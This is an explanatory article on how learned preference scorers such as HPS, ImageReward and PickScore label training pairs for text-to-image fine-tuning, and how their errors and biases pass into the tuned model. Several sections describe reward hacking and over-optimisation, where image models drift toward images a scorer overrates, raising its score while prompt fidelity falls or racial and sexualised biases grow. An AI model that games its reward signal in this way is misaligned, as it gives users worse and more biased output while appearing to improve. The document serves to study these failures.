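# Overfitting to the scorer that labels preference pairs in text-to-image training

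## Text-to-image models, preference pairs and the metrics

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers often train a finished model further to bring its pictures closer to what people like, a step called preference fine-tuning. This training uses preference pairs, each made up of two images generated for the same prompt, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. People used to mark the images, but now a learned scorer often does. The scorer is a neural network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a number meant to predict human preference. Using a scorer saves a great deal of money but risks metric overfitting, in which the tuned model improves on the scorer that labelled its pairs while other measures of quality stay the same or fall.

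*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a run in which a single scorer, the Human Preference Score (HPS), determined which image in each training pair was labelled as better. The run fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly available text-to-image model, on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of generated images. The tuned model beat the original on 89.90 per cent of prompts when scored by HPS, but on only 14.48 per cent when scored by LAION Aesthetic, which rates how attractive an image looks. Its win rates were closer to even on two other measures, at 49.49 per cent for similarity between image and prompt and 56.90 per cent for PickScore, another preference scorer.

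The figures don't establish whether the model got worse and HPS failed to detect it. The Aesthetic scorer is also a learned scorer with its own errors, and it doesn't take the prompt as input, so it would give a lower score to an image that gave up some polish to match the prompt. The flat result on prompt similarity lends little support to that explanation, though. Deciding between the two explanations takes some knowledge of how these models work and what each number measures.

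### From noise to image

Most of the models in question are diffusion models. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, give the idea in brief: training deliberately corrupts real images, and generation undoes the corruption. In training, the procedure takes an image x with its caption c, picks a noise level t, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

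xₜ = αₜx + σₜε

At low noise levels the picture is almost intact, and at the highest almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image xₜ and the caption c and estimates the noise ε as ε̂(xₜ, c). The training loss is the squared error of that estimate, ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖², averaged over many images and noise levels.

To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, often over about fifty steps, with the prompt as an input every time. Rough structure appears first and fine detail later, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes as characteristic of diffusion models. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Some newer models need only a single step.

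The training loss does not measure beauty or whether a viewer would be satisfied. A model can predict noise very well and still draw three cups when the prompt asks for four. Lamba and colleagues list wrong counts, wrong colours, blur and visible artefacts among the typical failures.

### What preference fine-tuning adds

Ordinary training teaches the model to estimate the noise in each image more accurately. Preference fine-tuning starts from the trained model, called the base model, and uses pairs of images. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method for stored pairs, each update pushes the model to denoise the preferred image better and the rejected image worse, both relative to a frozen copy of the base model. The tuned model then produces more images like the preferred ones.

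The rejected images are also useful in training. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this on SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured prompt-following by the percentage of questions about the prompt's content that a separate model answered correctly from the generated image. The base model scored 74.65%. Fine-tuning on the preferred images alone raised the score to 76.56%, and DPO, which also used the rejected images, raised it to 78.84%. More than half of DPO's gain over the base model therefore depended on the contrast between the preferred and rejected images, which the labeller supplies.

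### Why scorers replaced people

The main reason is cost. Karthik and colleagues estimate that human labels for Pick-a-Pic v2 would cost $47,950, based on 959,000 comparisons at five cents each. They take that rate from published guidelines for human evaluation. The estimate excludes the cost of generating the images.

They compare this with their own synthetic dataset, Syn-Pic. They took the same 58,000 prompts, generated one image per prompt with each of four models, and ranked the results with five learned scorers. Generation cost $185.60 and labelling less than $20, since each scorer needed only a few hours on one GPU, so the total was under $205.60.

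Pick-a-Pic v2 is usually said to have cost $50,000 and Syn-Pic $200. These figures give the right order of magnitude for the difference, but the datasets differ in size and the figures cover different work. Syn-Pic has 232,000 images and Pick-a-Pic v2 has 1,025,015. Syn-Pic ranks four images per prompt, which gives six pairs per prompt and 348,000 pairs in all. On the other hand, most of the $200 was spent on generating images, which the $50,000 doesn't include. The costs of labelling alone differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

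Human preference datasets also become outdated. The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 are 512 pixels on a side, while most recent models generate 1,024, and human choices among old images don't reflect later improvements in the models. A scorer can label a new set of images in an afternoon, but that doesn't show its labels are as good as human ones.

A handful of scorers recur throughout the literature:

| Scorer | Takes the prompt as input? | What its number is meant to capture |
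|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Yes | How people would rate the image for that prompt |
| PickScore | Yes | Which image a Pick-a-Pic user would choose |
| HPSv2 | Yes | Human preference between images (second version of HPS) |
| LAION Aesthetic | No | How attractive the image looks |
| MPS | Yes | Human preference along several dimensions |
| VQAScore | Yes | How likely it is that the prompt fits the image |
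| VILA | No | Aesthetic appeal, learned partly from viewers' comments on photographs |

Any of them can serve as the labelling scorer, which determines the preferred image in each pair, or as a held-out scorer, which is used only to test the tuned model. Most experiments compare the two roles and usually add one or both of the older measures FID and CLIPScore.

### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images, normally a generated set and a real one. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it for an earlier kind of image generator. Every image goes through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection, and the last pooling layer supplies a list of features. Each set then reduces to the mean m of its features and their covariance matrix C, which records how much the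 features vary and how they vary together. With subscript 1 for the generated images and 2 for the real ones,

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared distance between the means grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one. The covariance term grows when the spread differs. With only one feature, of standard deviation s₁ in one set and s₂ in the other, the whole formula shrinks to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)². So a model whose images are right on average but too much alike still gets a worse FID. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets agree in mean and covariance; the formula treats the features as Gaussian, and any other difference between the sets drops out.

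Heusel and colleagues checked FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that it rose steadily with the damage. They used 50,000 images for the generated side of the comparison.

The formula for FID doesn't include the prompt, so the score stays the same even if the prompts are shuffled among the generated images and a request for a dog is matched with a picture of a cathedral. FID also needs a set of images, because a single image has no covariance. It therefore can't be used to label preference pairs, which is part of its appeal as an outside check.

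FID is a rough check on visual quality. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani and colleagues compared several models and found that FID ranked CogView2 first, while human raters ranked Stable Diffusion first for fidelity and CogView2 third. The features FID uses are probably part of the problem. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) collects evidence that features learned from ImageNet work poorly for images unlike ImageNet's, such as human faces, and that FID rated diffusion models lower than people did on one set of face photographs.

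### CLIPScore

CLIPScore measures how well an image matches a text. It rests on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web, one turning an image into a vector v and the other turning a text into a vector c. Training pulled the vectors of true image-caption pairs together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as

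CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. In practice they saw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches these to fill the range from 0 to 1. Many text-to-image papers drop the factor and print the cosine times 100, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

Hessel and colleagues built the measure to judge captions for given photographs. Text-to-image research uses it to judge images for a given prompt, but the score depends only on the angle between the image and text vectors and has no separate term for sharpness, correct anatomy or pleasing light. An image of a dog with a melted paw may match "a photo of a dog" very well because the dog is still recognisable.

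CLIPScore can be misleading even as a measure of how well an image matches its caption, which is what it is meant to measure. Otani and colleagues found that images from two models, LAFITE and Stable Diffusion, got higher CLIPScores than real photographs with their human-written captions, although human raters judged the real photographs to be the best matches.

FID leaves out the prompt, and CLIPScore largely leaves out quality. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tested a combination of the two. The combination reproduced human rankings with 60 per cent accuracy in one test, but with only 30 per cent accuracy on HPDv2, a collection of human preferences, which was lower than either measure alone.

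This weakness makes it harder to conclude that a model has overfit to a metric. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) cites experiments in which ImageReward agreed with human rankings better than FID or CLIPScore did. So if a model tuned on ImageReward's choices gains on ImageReward and drops on CLIPScore, the drop suggests harm but doesn't prove it. A drop on several independent measures would be stronger evidence, and human judgement would be stronger still.

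### Win rates

A win rate is the share of prompts on which one model's image scores above another's. A rate of 50 per cent means that neither model wins more often. The rate doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a small but consistent advantage can produce a win rate near 90 per cent.

Tamboli and colleagues generated five images per prompt with each model, kept the highest score on each metric, and compared those scores. Their win rates therefore describe each model's best of five images rather than its typical image, and a model's HPS and Aesthetic scores for the same prompt may come from different images.

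### Fixed pairs and reinforcement learning

When a scorer labels preference pairs, the data is fixed before training. The scorer compares the two images in each pair, and DPO then trains on the stored labels without using the scorer again. The HPS run on Pick-a-Pic pairs is an example, since its images never changed.

Reinforcement learning uses the scorer throughout training. The model generates images, the scorer rates them, an update makes highly rated images more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. This usually takes much more computation. Karthik and colleagues report that tuning SDXL on stored rankings took about 6 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor, while methods that optimise a scorer directly took 64 to 95 such days, even though they used a smaller model and smaller images.

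The difference affects how a model can overfit to the scorer. With fixed pairs, the scorer's mistakes reach the model only through images that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model can drift towards images that the scorer overrates, get higher scores for them, and drift further, which Lamba and colleagues call reward hacking. Results from one setting may therefore not hold in the other. The sections below draw on both and indicate when evidence comes from reinforcement learning or another method that keeps querying the scorer.

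Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, tuned SD-Turbo, a one-step image generator, on pairs renewed before each update. For each prompt, the current model generated 24 candidates, the scorer ranked them, and the procedure drew 12 pairs from the ranking. With ImageReward as the scorer, the average ImageReward score (times 10) rose from 5.75 to 16.25, but CLIP similarity (times 100) fell from 26.47 to 23.98 and HPSv2 (times 100) fell from 35.80 to 32.56. PickScore fell slightly. The LAION Aesthetic score, which had collapsed in the HPS run on fixed pairs, rose slightly, from 6.05 to 6.31.

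## What ImageReward and PickScore measure, and where they err

ImageReward, which ranked the candidate images in the SD-Turbo run, and PickScore were both trained on human choices between images. What each measures therefore depends on who made the choices, what those people had in mind, and how training turned their choices into a number.

### Annotators and app users

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) picked 10,000 varied prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the images made from them. Each prompt had four to nine images. Trained annotators from a data-annotation company rated every image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A written guide explained how to weigh these qualities when they conflicted, and inspectors double-checked the work.

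Two months of annotation produced valid rankings for 8,878 prompts. A ranking of k images contains up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the rankings yielded 136,892 pairs. The usual description, "137k expert comparisons", is accurate, but the pairs are not independent judgements, because each prompt contributes about fifteen of them on average.

ImageReward starts from BLIP, a model already trained on images and their captions. BLIP's text encoder combines information from the image with the words as it processes them, and a small final network reduces the result to one number. The model overfitted quickly during training, and Xu and colleagues got their best result by freezing 70% of BLIP's transformer layers.

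PickScore learned from people who were making pictures for themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again. The training set held 583,747 such examples, covering 37,523 prompts from 4,375 users. The network is a fine-tuned CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP. Its score for a prompt x and an image y is the inner product of their two vectors times a learned constant T:

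s(x, y) = T · E_txt(x) · E_img(y)

ImageReward's annotators followed instructions about what counts as better, while Pick-a-Pic's users judged images only by their own idea of the picture they wanted, which the prompt may have described badly.

### The training loss

Both scorers learn from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a hidden score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend on the difference between their scores. For a prompt T and images xᵢ and xⱼ, with f as the scorer,

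P(xᵢ beats xⱼ) = σ(f(T, xᵢ) − f(T, xⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer assigns to the human choice:

loss = −log σ(f(T, xᵢ) − f(T, xⱼ)), where people preferred xᵢ

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a predicted chance of 88% and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. PickScore's loss passes the two scores through a softmax, which is the same formula when there are two images. Its only addition is for ties, where the target is 50% for each image and the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

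The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt would not change the loss, so the training data don't determine which score means "good enough". The size of the difference reflects how predictable the choice is, not how much better one image is, so a small blemish that everyone notices can produce a large difference.

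When the scorer labels preference pairs, the image with the higher score becomes the preferred one, even if both images are wrong. For example, the prompt might ask for six aeroplanes when one image shows four and the other shows five. The label would be the same if both images were excellent.

### How often the scorers agree with people

On 6,399 test pairs from 466 prompts, ImageReward matched the human choice 65.14% of the time, compared with 57.76% for the original BLIP, 57.35% for LAION Aesthetic, 54.82% for CLIP and 50% for random guessing. In a separate sample of 778 pairs, Xu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs on average, and two researchers on 71.2%. ImageReward therefore agrees with an annotator about as often as another annotator does, and some of its apparent errors are differences of taste. The comparison slightly favors ImageReward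 because the 466 test prompts came from annotators who agreed unusually well with the researchers.

The figure also depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, a paper on fine-tuning image models by reinforcement learning, checked ImageReward against human labels before training on it:

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | ImageReward | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
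| Colour | 804 | 86.06% | 82.46% | 77.36% |
| Location | 691 | 79.73% | 80.60% | 78.14% |
| Composition | 13,228 | 79.65% | 70.98% | 70.98% |
| Counting | 1,154 | 73.65% | 66.11% | 61.61% |
| Complex | 6,399 | 65.13% | 54.83% | 57.79% |

The last row uses ImageReward's own test set, so it isn't a fresh test, and its number is almost identical to the one above for that reason. The other rows are easier because Fan and colleagues built the pairs from people's yes-or-no verdicts on each image, so a typical pair sets a plainly right image against a plainly wrong one. Counting is still the weakest of the four simple categories, and on location the untuned CLIP does slightly better than ImageReward.

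PickScore reached 70.5% on 500 held-out choices from its own application. That score is not directly comparable with ImageReward's 65%, because Kirstain and colleagues gave half a point when only the user or only the scorer declared a tie, which raises random guessing to 56.8%. On the same test, ImageReward got 61.1% and human experts got 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the experts were the team's friends and colleagues and did not know what the user had wanted, so the result means that PickScore predicts a user's choice slightly better than people who don't know the user's intent.

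A later test gives a similar ordering. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, found that PickScore picked the human favourite in 74.80% of pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, against 66.98% for HPSv2 and 64.58% for ImageReward. PickScore has an advantage in this test because it was trained on an earlier release of the same collection.

### Random and systematic error

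If a scorer agrees with people on 65% of pairs, the harm from the other 35% depends on whether those disagreements have anything in common.

Suppose the scorer's mistakes are random. A trained scorer always gives the same image the same number, so "random" here means only that the mistakes are unrelated to any property an image model could learn. If one image in each of 10,000 pairs is sharper and people always choose it, randomly mislabelling 35% of the pairs leaves 6,500 labels in favour of sharpness and 3,500 against. The labels still clearly favour sharpness, though less strongly than people do.

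If people are evenly split over 10,000 pairs in which one image has stronger colours, but the scorer marks the more colourful image as preferred in 55% of them, that image wins in 1,000 more pairs than it loses. Chance alone would seldom produce a surplus of more than about 200. An image model trained on these labels can learn to use stronger colours, although people have no overall preference for them. More data makes this bias worse, because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while random variation grows only with its square root.

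Accuracy figures cannot reveal a scorer's bias towards colour. When people are evenly split on a pair for reasons unrelated to colour, a scorer agrees with them half the time whether or not it favours colour. To find systematic errors, researchers have to vary one property of the images and check whether the scores rise or fall, or sort the errors by type of prompt.

### Counting, and the TIA2 benchmark

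Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, sorted errors by type of prompt. Their benchmark, TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment), has 550 prompts: 100 varied ones from existing collections, 150 that ask for a number of objects, such as "four deer", and 300 that combine two objects, such as "a bird and an umbrella". Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 50 images for each prompt. Three annotators judged by majority vote whether each of the 27,500 images matched its prompt.

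The measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a matching image outscores a non-matching one for the same prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect scorer gives 1.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

Training on human choices helped, but the overall figures in the counting column obscure a steep decline as the requested number rises. Kim and colleagues also list the values for each object and number. Averaged over their 25 kinds of object, ImageReward scores 0.84 when the prompt asks for two and 0.51, about the level of guessing, when it asks for six. PickScore falls from 0.87 to 0.59. Some single prompts are far below 0.5, such as six aeroplanes under ImageReward (0.14) and six chairs under PickScore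 (0.18), which means that images with the right number usually got the lower score. Each single-prompt value is based on 50 images, perhaps only a few of them correct, so none is very reliable on its own. The average decline from two to six is much better supported.

Kim and colleagues then had each scorer pick the best of 16, 64 or 256 images, a test that isolates the scorer because it involves no training. The images BLIP-2 chose got worse as the pool grew. CLIP's choices sometimes became less realistic, and some of ImageReward's showed objects only partly in view. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the scores, once by weighting a fixed set of images and once by reinforcement learning. They conclude that over-optimisation occurs notably with scorers that agree poorly with people, though their sample images also show damage from ImageReward and PickScore.

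The conclusion is plausible, but it rests largely on sample images. The human evaluation compared a model tuned on TextNorm, the team's own recalibrated score, with the base model and models tuned on ImageReward and PickScore. It did not include models tuned on CLIP or BLIP-2, so it can't confirm that tuning on the worst scorers damaged the models most.

### Lower scores for extra detail

Ba and colleagues tested how scorers rate images with more detail than the prompt specifies. They used language models to add matching style and content to short prompts, generated images from both versions, and scored both images against the short prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, expanding the prompt lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914, CLIP similarity from 0.340 to 0.326 and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. It raised the LAION Aesthetic score, which doesn't depend on the prompt,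 from 6.555 to 6.780. In a further test with 800 prompts and six generators, images from expanded prompts also scored lower.

Ba and colleagues explain the drop with a rough formula. Write I(v) for the information in the image, I(t) for the information in the text and I(v;t) for what the two share. Then

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v;t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

Detail that the prompt doesn't mention lowers the score because it adds to I(v) but not to I(v;t). If the text holds 4 units of information and the image contains all of them, an image of 9 units scores 4/6, or 0.67, and an image of 16 units scores 4/8, or 0.50. The formula is more an analogy with cosine similarity than a derivation. It suits CLIP and PickScore, which compare separate text and image vectors, better than ImageReward, which mixes text and image before scoring.

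Whether the drop is an error depends on which image people prefer, and someone who asks for a cat may not want a cat in a candlelit library. Ba and colleagues mostly assumed that people prefer the refined image, treating it as the better one by construction. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but this doesn't show that people would choose them over the plainer images.

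For PickScore the effect is only about 0.1% of the score, and another test had the opposite result. That test compared refined images with the human favourites from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore scored the refined image higher in 75.37% of pairs, ImageReward in 58.02% and CLIP in 52.80%. The two results are compatible. The refined images in the second test came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the human favourites from older models, so a better generator may have outweighed any penalty for detail.

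They also tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on each scorer without preference pairs, by passing the scorer's gradient directly into the image model. Tuning on PickScore raised PickScore to 22.719 and LAION Aesthetic to 6.924, but lowered CLIP similarity to 0.332. It also added detail to the images, contrary to what a penalty on detail would predict. The harm appeared in the colour scores on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt specifies. The score for colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and the score for putting the right colour on the right object fell from 0.55 to 0.48. Kirstain and colleagues had similarly found that PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP-H did, and that this image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt. Tuning on ImageReward did no similar harm, as CLIP similarity held steady at 0.340 and the mean GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.70.

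### Sexualised images and demographic shifts

The errors with the clearest direction concern people in the images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of three one-step image generators fixed and adjusted only the starting noise to raise a scorer's score. Comparing the images before and after the adjustment shows which changes the scorer rewards.

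PickScore made images more sexualised. For prompts such as "full body photo of a female person", the share of images that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for male subjects. The exposed share of the body also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. No other scorer tested had as large an effect.

Raising an image's ImageReward score often changed the person shown from Black to White. Abdel Magid and colleagues started with images of people of known appearance and raised the score using prompts that mentioned no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Of the images that first showed a Black person, 80.5% showed a White person afterwards, compared with 86.1% for HPS and 8.0% for PickScore. PickScore's rate was below the 10.4% for a control objective that used no training data and rewarded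 only fine texture. Raising the ImageReward score also changed more than 39% of female subjects to male.

A CLIP-based classifier assigned the race and gender labels by comparing each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender, and it surely made mistakes. But those mistakes would also affect the control, and they can't explain a gap between 10% and 80%. When the procedure lowered the ImageReward score instead of raising it, only 21.3% of Black subjects became White, so the direction of the score change matters, not just the disturbance.

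Evidence from scoring images without any optimisation is more relevant to preference pairs. Abdel Magid and colleagues gave the scorers sets of matched images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. ImageReward and HPS generally ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering descriptions such as "dishonest". PickScore showed a smaller tendency in the same direction. When a prompt named an occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to images of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The matched images sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or backgrounds, but the pattern recurred across the datasets.

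### What an image model could learn from each error

Random errors give an image model nothing in particular to learn. They slow down its learning of whatever the correct labels have in common.

The counting error could train the model to ignore the number of objects in a prompt. When a prompt specifies six objects, ImageReward's labels carry almost no information about whether an image contains six, so the model would learn from other differences between the two images, such as sharpness or composition. On prompts where images with the right number tend to score lower, the labels would train the model towards the wrong number.

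ImageReward gives lower scores to extra detail, so a model trained on its labels could learn to draw only what the prompt names and leave the rest of the image bare. A model trained on PickScore's labels would more likely learn to make attractive images whose colours differ from those requested. It could also learn to undress people, women more than men, when the prompt doesn't call for it. Training on labels from ImageReward or HPS could lead a model to draw a White person whenever the prompt doesn't specify race, and ImageReward's labels could also lead it to draw men more often.

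A model can learn any of these lessons only from pairs whose images differ in the relevant way. If both images in every pair show a White man in a suit, the labels can't move the model towards or away from White men. The noise experiments had no such limit, so their percentages indicate which way labels might push an image model, but not how far.

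## How the scorer's judgement passes into the image model

The steps between the score and the trained weights determine how much a scorer's errors affect the image model. A typical run generates several images for each prompt, scores them, keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring images as a preference pair, discards the scores, and trains on the pairs with DPO.

### From prompts to labelled pairs

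Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, ran this pipeline on SDXL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They took 100,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated 16 images for each, using the same model they would then tune. In the single-scorer runs, one scorer rated all 16 images. They used the highest-scoring image as the preferred image, x⁺, and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected image, x⁻, and discarded the other 14. They also tried 8 and 32 images per prompt, but chose 16 to balance computation and performance.

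Other runs form their pairs differently. Karthik and colleagues ranked one image from each of four models, and Tamboli and colleagues relabelled existing pairs.

DPO uses only the order of the two scores. Tamboli and colleagues set the label to +1 if the first image scores at least as high as the second, and −1 otherwise. Scores of 1.9 and 0.2 therefore give the same label as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1.7 means an 85% chance that people prefer the first image, and a gap of 0.01 means barely more than 50%, but DPO treats both labels as certain.

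### Why the extremes favour inflated scores

An image's score s is its true quality q plus the scorer's error e, or s = q + e. An image can score highest out of 16 because of high quality or high error, and usually both are above average.

Suppose an image's score is its quality plus the scorer's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among 16 images, the highest score is on average about 2.5 above the mean and the lowest about 2.5 below it, with error accounting for half of each difference. If the highest-scoring image is labelled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected, they therefore differ on average by about 2.5 in quality and 2.5 in error. If the scorer had labelled two random images instead, the average difference would be only about 0.8 in each.

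Taking the extremes makes the labels more accurate. In this example, the preferred image is truly better in about 99% of pairs, compared with 75% when the two images are random. But the gap in the scorer's error between the two images grows as much as the gap in their quality. This matters when the error comes from a property that the image model can learn, such as strong colours, because the two images in each pair then differ more in that property.

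Choosing the highest-scoring image as the preferred one amplifies rare, large scoring errors the most. Suppose one image in 100 has a flaw that raises its score above that of every image without the flaw. With 16 images per prompt, 15% of prompts have at least one image with the flaw, so 15% of the preferred images have it. With 32 images per prompt, the figure is more than a quarter.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) analyses when a higher score stops indicating higher quality. If the scorer's error is normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, expected quality can fall at the top of the range, because the highest scores become more likely to come from a bad image with a very large error than from a good image with a smaller one.

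### The objective and its solution

DPO starts from an objective that trades a higher score against change in the model. For a prompt c, let p_ref(x|c) be the probability that the base model generates the image x, and p(x|c) the probability that the tuned model does. The aim is to choose p to maximise

E[s(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here E is the average over images from the tuned model, and s(x, c) is the score of image x for prompt c. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the same images. It is zero when the tuned and base models are identical and grows as they differ more. Beta sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a large beta keeps the tuned model close to the base model.

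The best possible p has an exact formula:

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(s(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into

β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best choice. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states the same result for diffusion models and calls it standard.

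Tuning should multiply the base model's probability of generating each image by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's score. An extra point of score makes an image 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β is 1, 7.4 times when β is 0.5, and 1.1 times when β is 10. An image that the base model never generates keeps a probability of zero. Since exp((q + e)/β) = exp(q/β) · exp(e/β), a point of error (e) raises an image's probability exactly as much as a point of quality (q).

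### The DPO loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for p* and rearranging gives the score in terms of the two models:

s(x, c) = β log[p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β log Z(c)

Z(c) is a sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute. But both images in a pair share the same prompt and therefore the same Z(c), so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model in training, p_θ, in place of p*. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights. The result is

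loss = −log σ(β log[p_θ(x⁺|c)/p_ref(x⁺|c)] − β log[p_θ(x⁻|c)/p_ref(x⁻|c)])

with σ the same S-shaped function as in the scorer's own training. The quantity inside σ is the margin. It is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred image, relative to the base model, by a larger factor than that of the rejected image. Training starts with p_θ equal to p_ref, so the margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69.

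The score itself has disappeared from the loss. The scorer's only influence is its choice of which image is x⁺ and which is x⁻.

### The diffusion version

A diffusion model doesn't supply p_θ(x|c) directly, because an image's probability combines every denoising path that could have produced it. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced, replaces the probabilities with denoising errors. Lai and colleagues derive it in three moves:

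- The probability of a whole path is a product over its denoising steps, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum over steps.
- Training picks one step at random and scales it up, which avoids computing the whole sum. Because −log σ is a convex function, the average of this cheaper loss is an upper bound on the original one.
- Each step is Gaussian, and the logarithm of a Gaussian probability is a constant minus a squared error. The ratio between the two models therefore becomes a difference between two denoising errors.

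In the form that Karthik and colleagues use, each image x gets a number d(x) that compares the tuned model with its frozen copy:

d(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(xₜ, c)‖²

loss = −log σ(−β[d(x⁺) − d(x⁻)])

As before, xₜ is the image with noise ε mixed in. The tuned model estimates that noise as ε_θ, and the frozen base model estimates it as ε_ref. If d(x) is negative, the tuned model denoises the image better than the base model does. The loss falls when d(x⁺) drops below d(x⁻).

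Very small changes in the model's error are enough to reduce the DPO loss sharply. Lee and colleagues tried beta values of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 when tuning SDXL with DPO. With beta at 2,000, and ignoring any extra weighting of noise levels, lowering the error on the preferred image by 0.0005 and raising it on the rejected image by 0.0005 gives a margin of 2 and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13.

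This beta also absorbs the number of denoising steps and other constants, so its values are not comparable with those in the original objective. The values don't carry over between models either. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the same team tried 100, 200 and 300. The team also gave different noise levels different weights, which amounts to using a different beta at each level.

### How every other metric moves

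The formula for p* predicts what happens to any metric that gives each image a number. Fix a prompt, write λ for 1/β, and consider the family of models

p_λ(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(λs(x)) / Z(λ)

At λ = 0 this is the base model, and a larger λ means stronger optimisation of the score. Let m(x) be the metric. Its mean under p_λ is a ratio of two averages over the base model's images:

E_λ[m] = E_ref[m · exp(λs)] / E_ref[exp(λs)]

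Differentiating exp(λs) with respect to λ multiplies it by s. The quotient rule then gives

dE_λ[m]/dλ = E_λ[m·s] − E_λ[m] · E_λ[s] = Cov_λ(m, s)

The mean of the metric m changes at a rate equal to m's covariance with the labelling score s over the current model's images. The covariance is positive if images that score above average on s also tend to score above average on m.

If m is the labelling score itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. The labelling score therefore rises as long as the current model's images differ in score. Any other metric rises if its covariance with the labelling score is positive and falls if it is negative. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses this result to state when a stand-in measure improves while the true value stalls or declines. That paper is a working draft, but the identity is standard and can be derived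 in the few lines above.

When m is true quality q and the score is s = q + e, where e is the scorer's error, the rate of change is Var(q) + Cov(q, e). Quality falls only if the error tends to be higher for worse images, strongly enough that the negative covariance outweighs the variance of quality. In this ideal setting, an inaccurate scorer would still improve the images if its errors were unrelated to quality.

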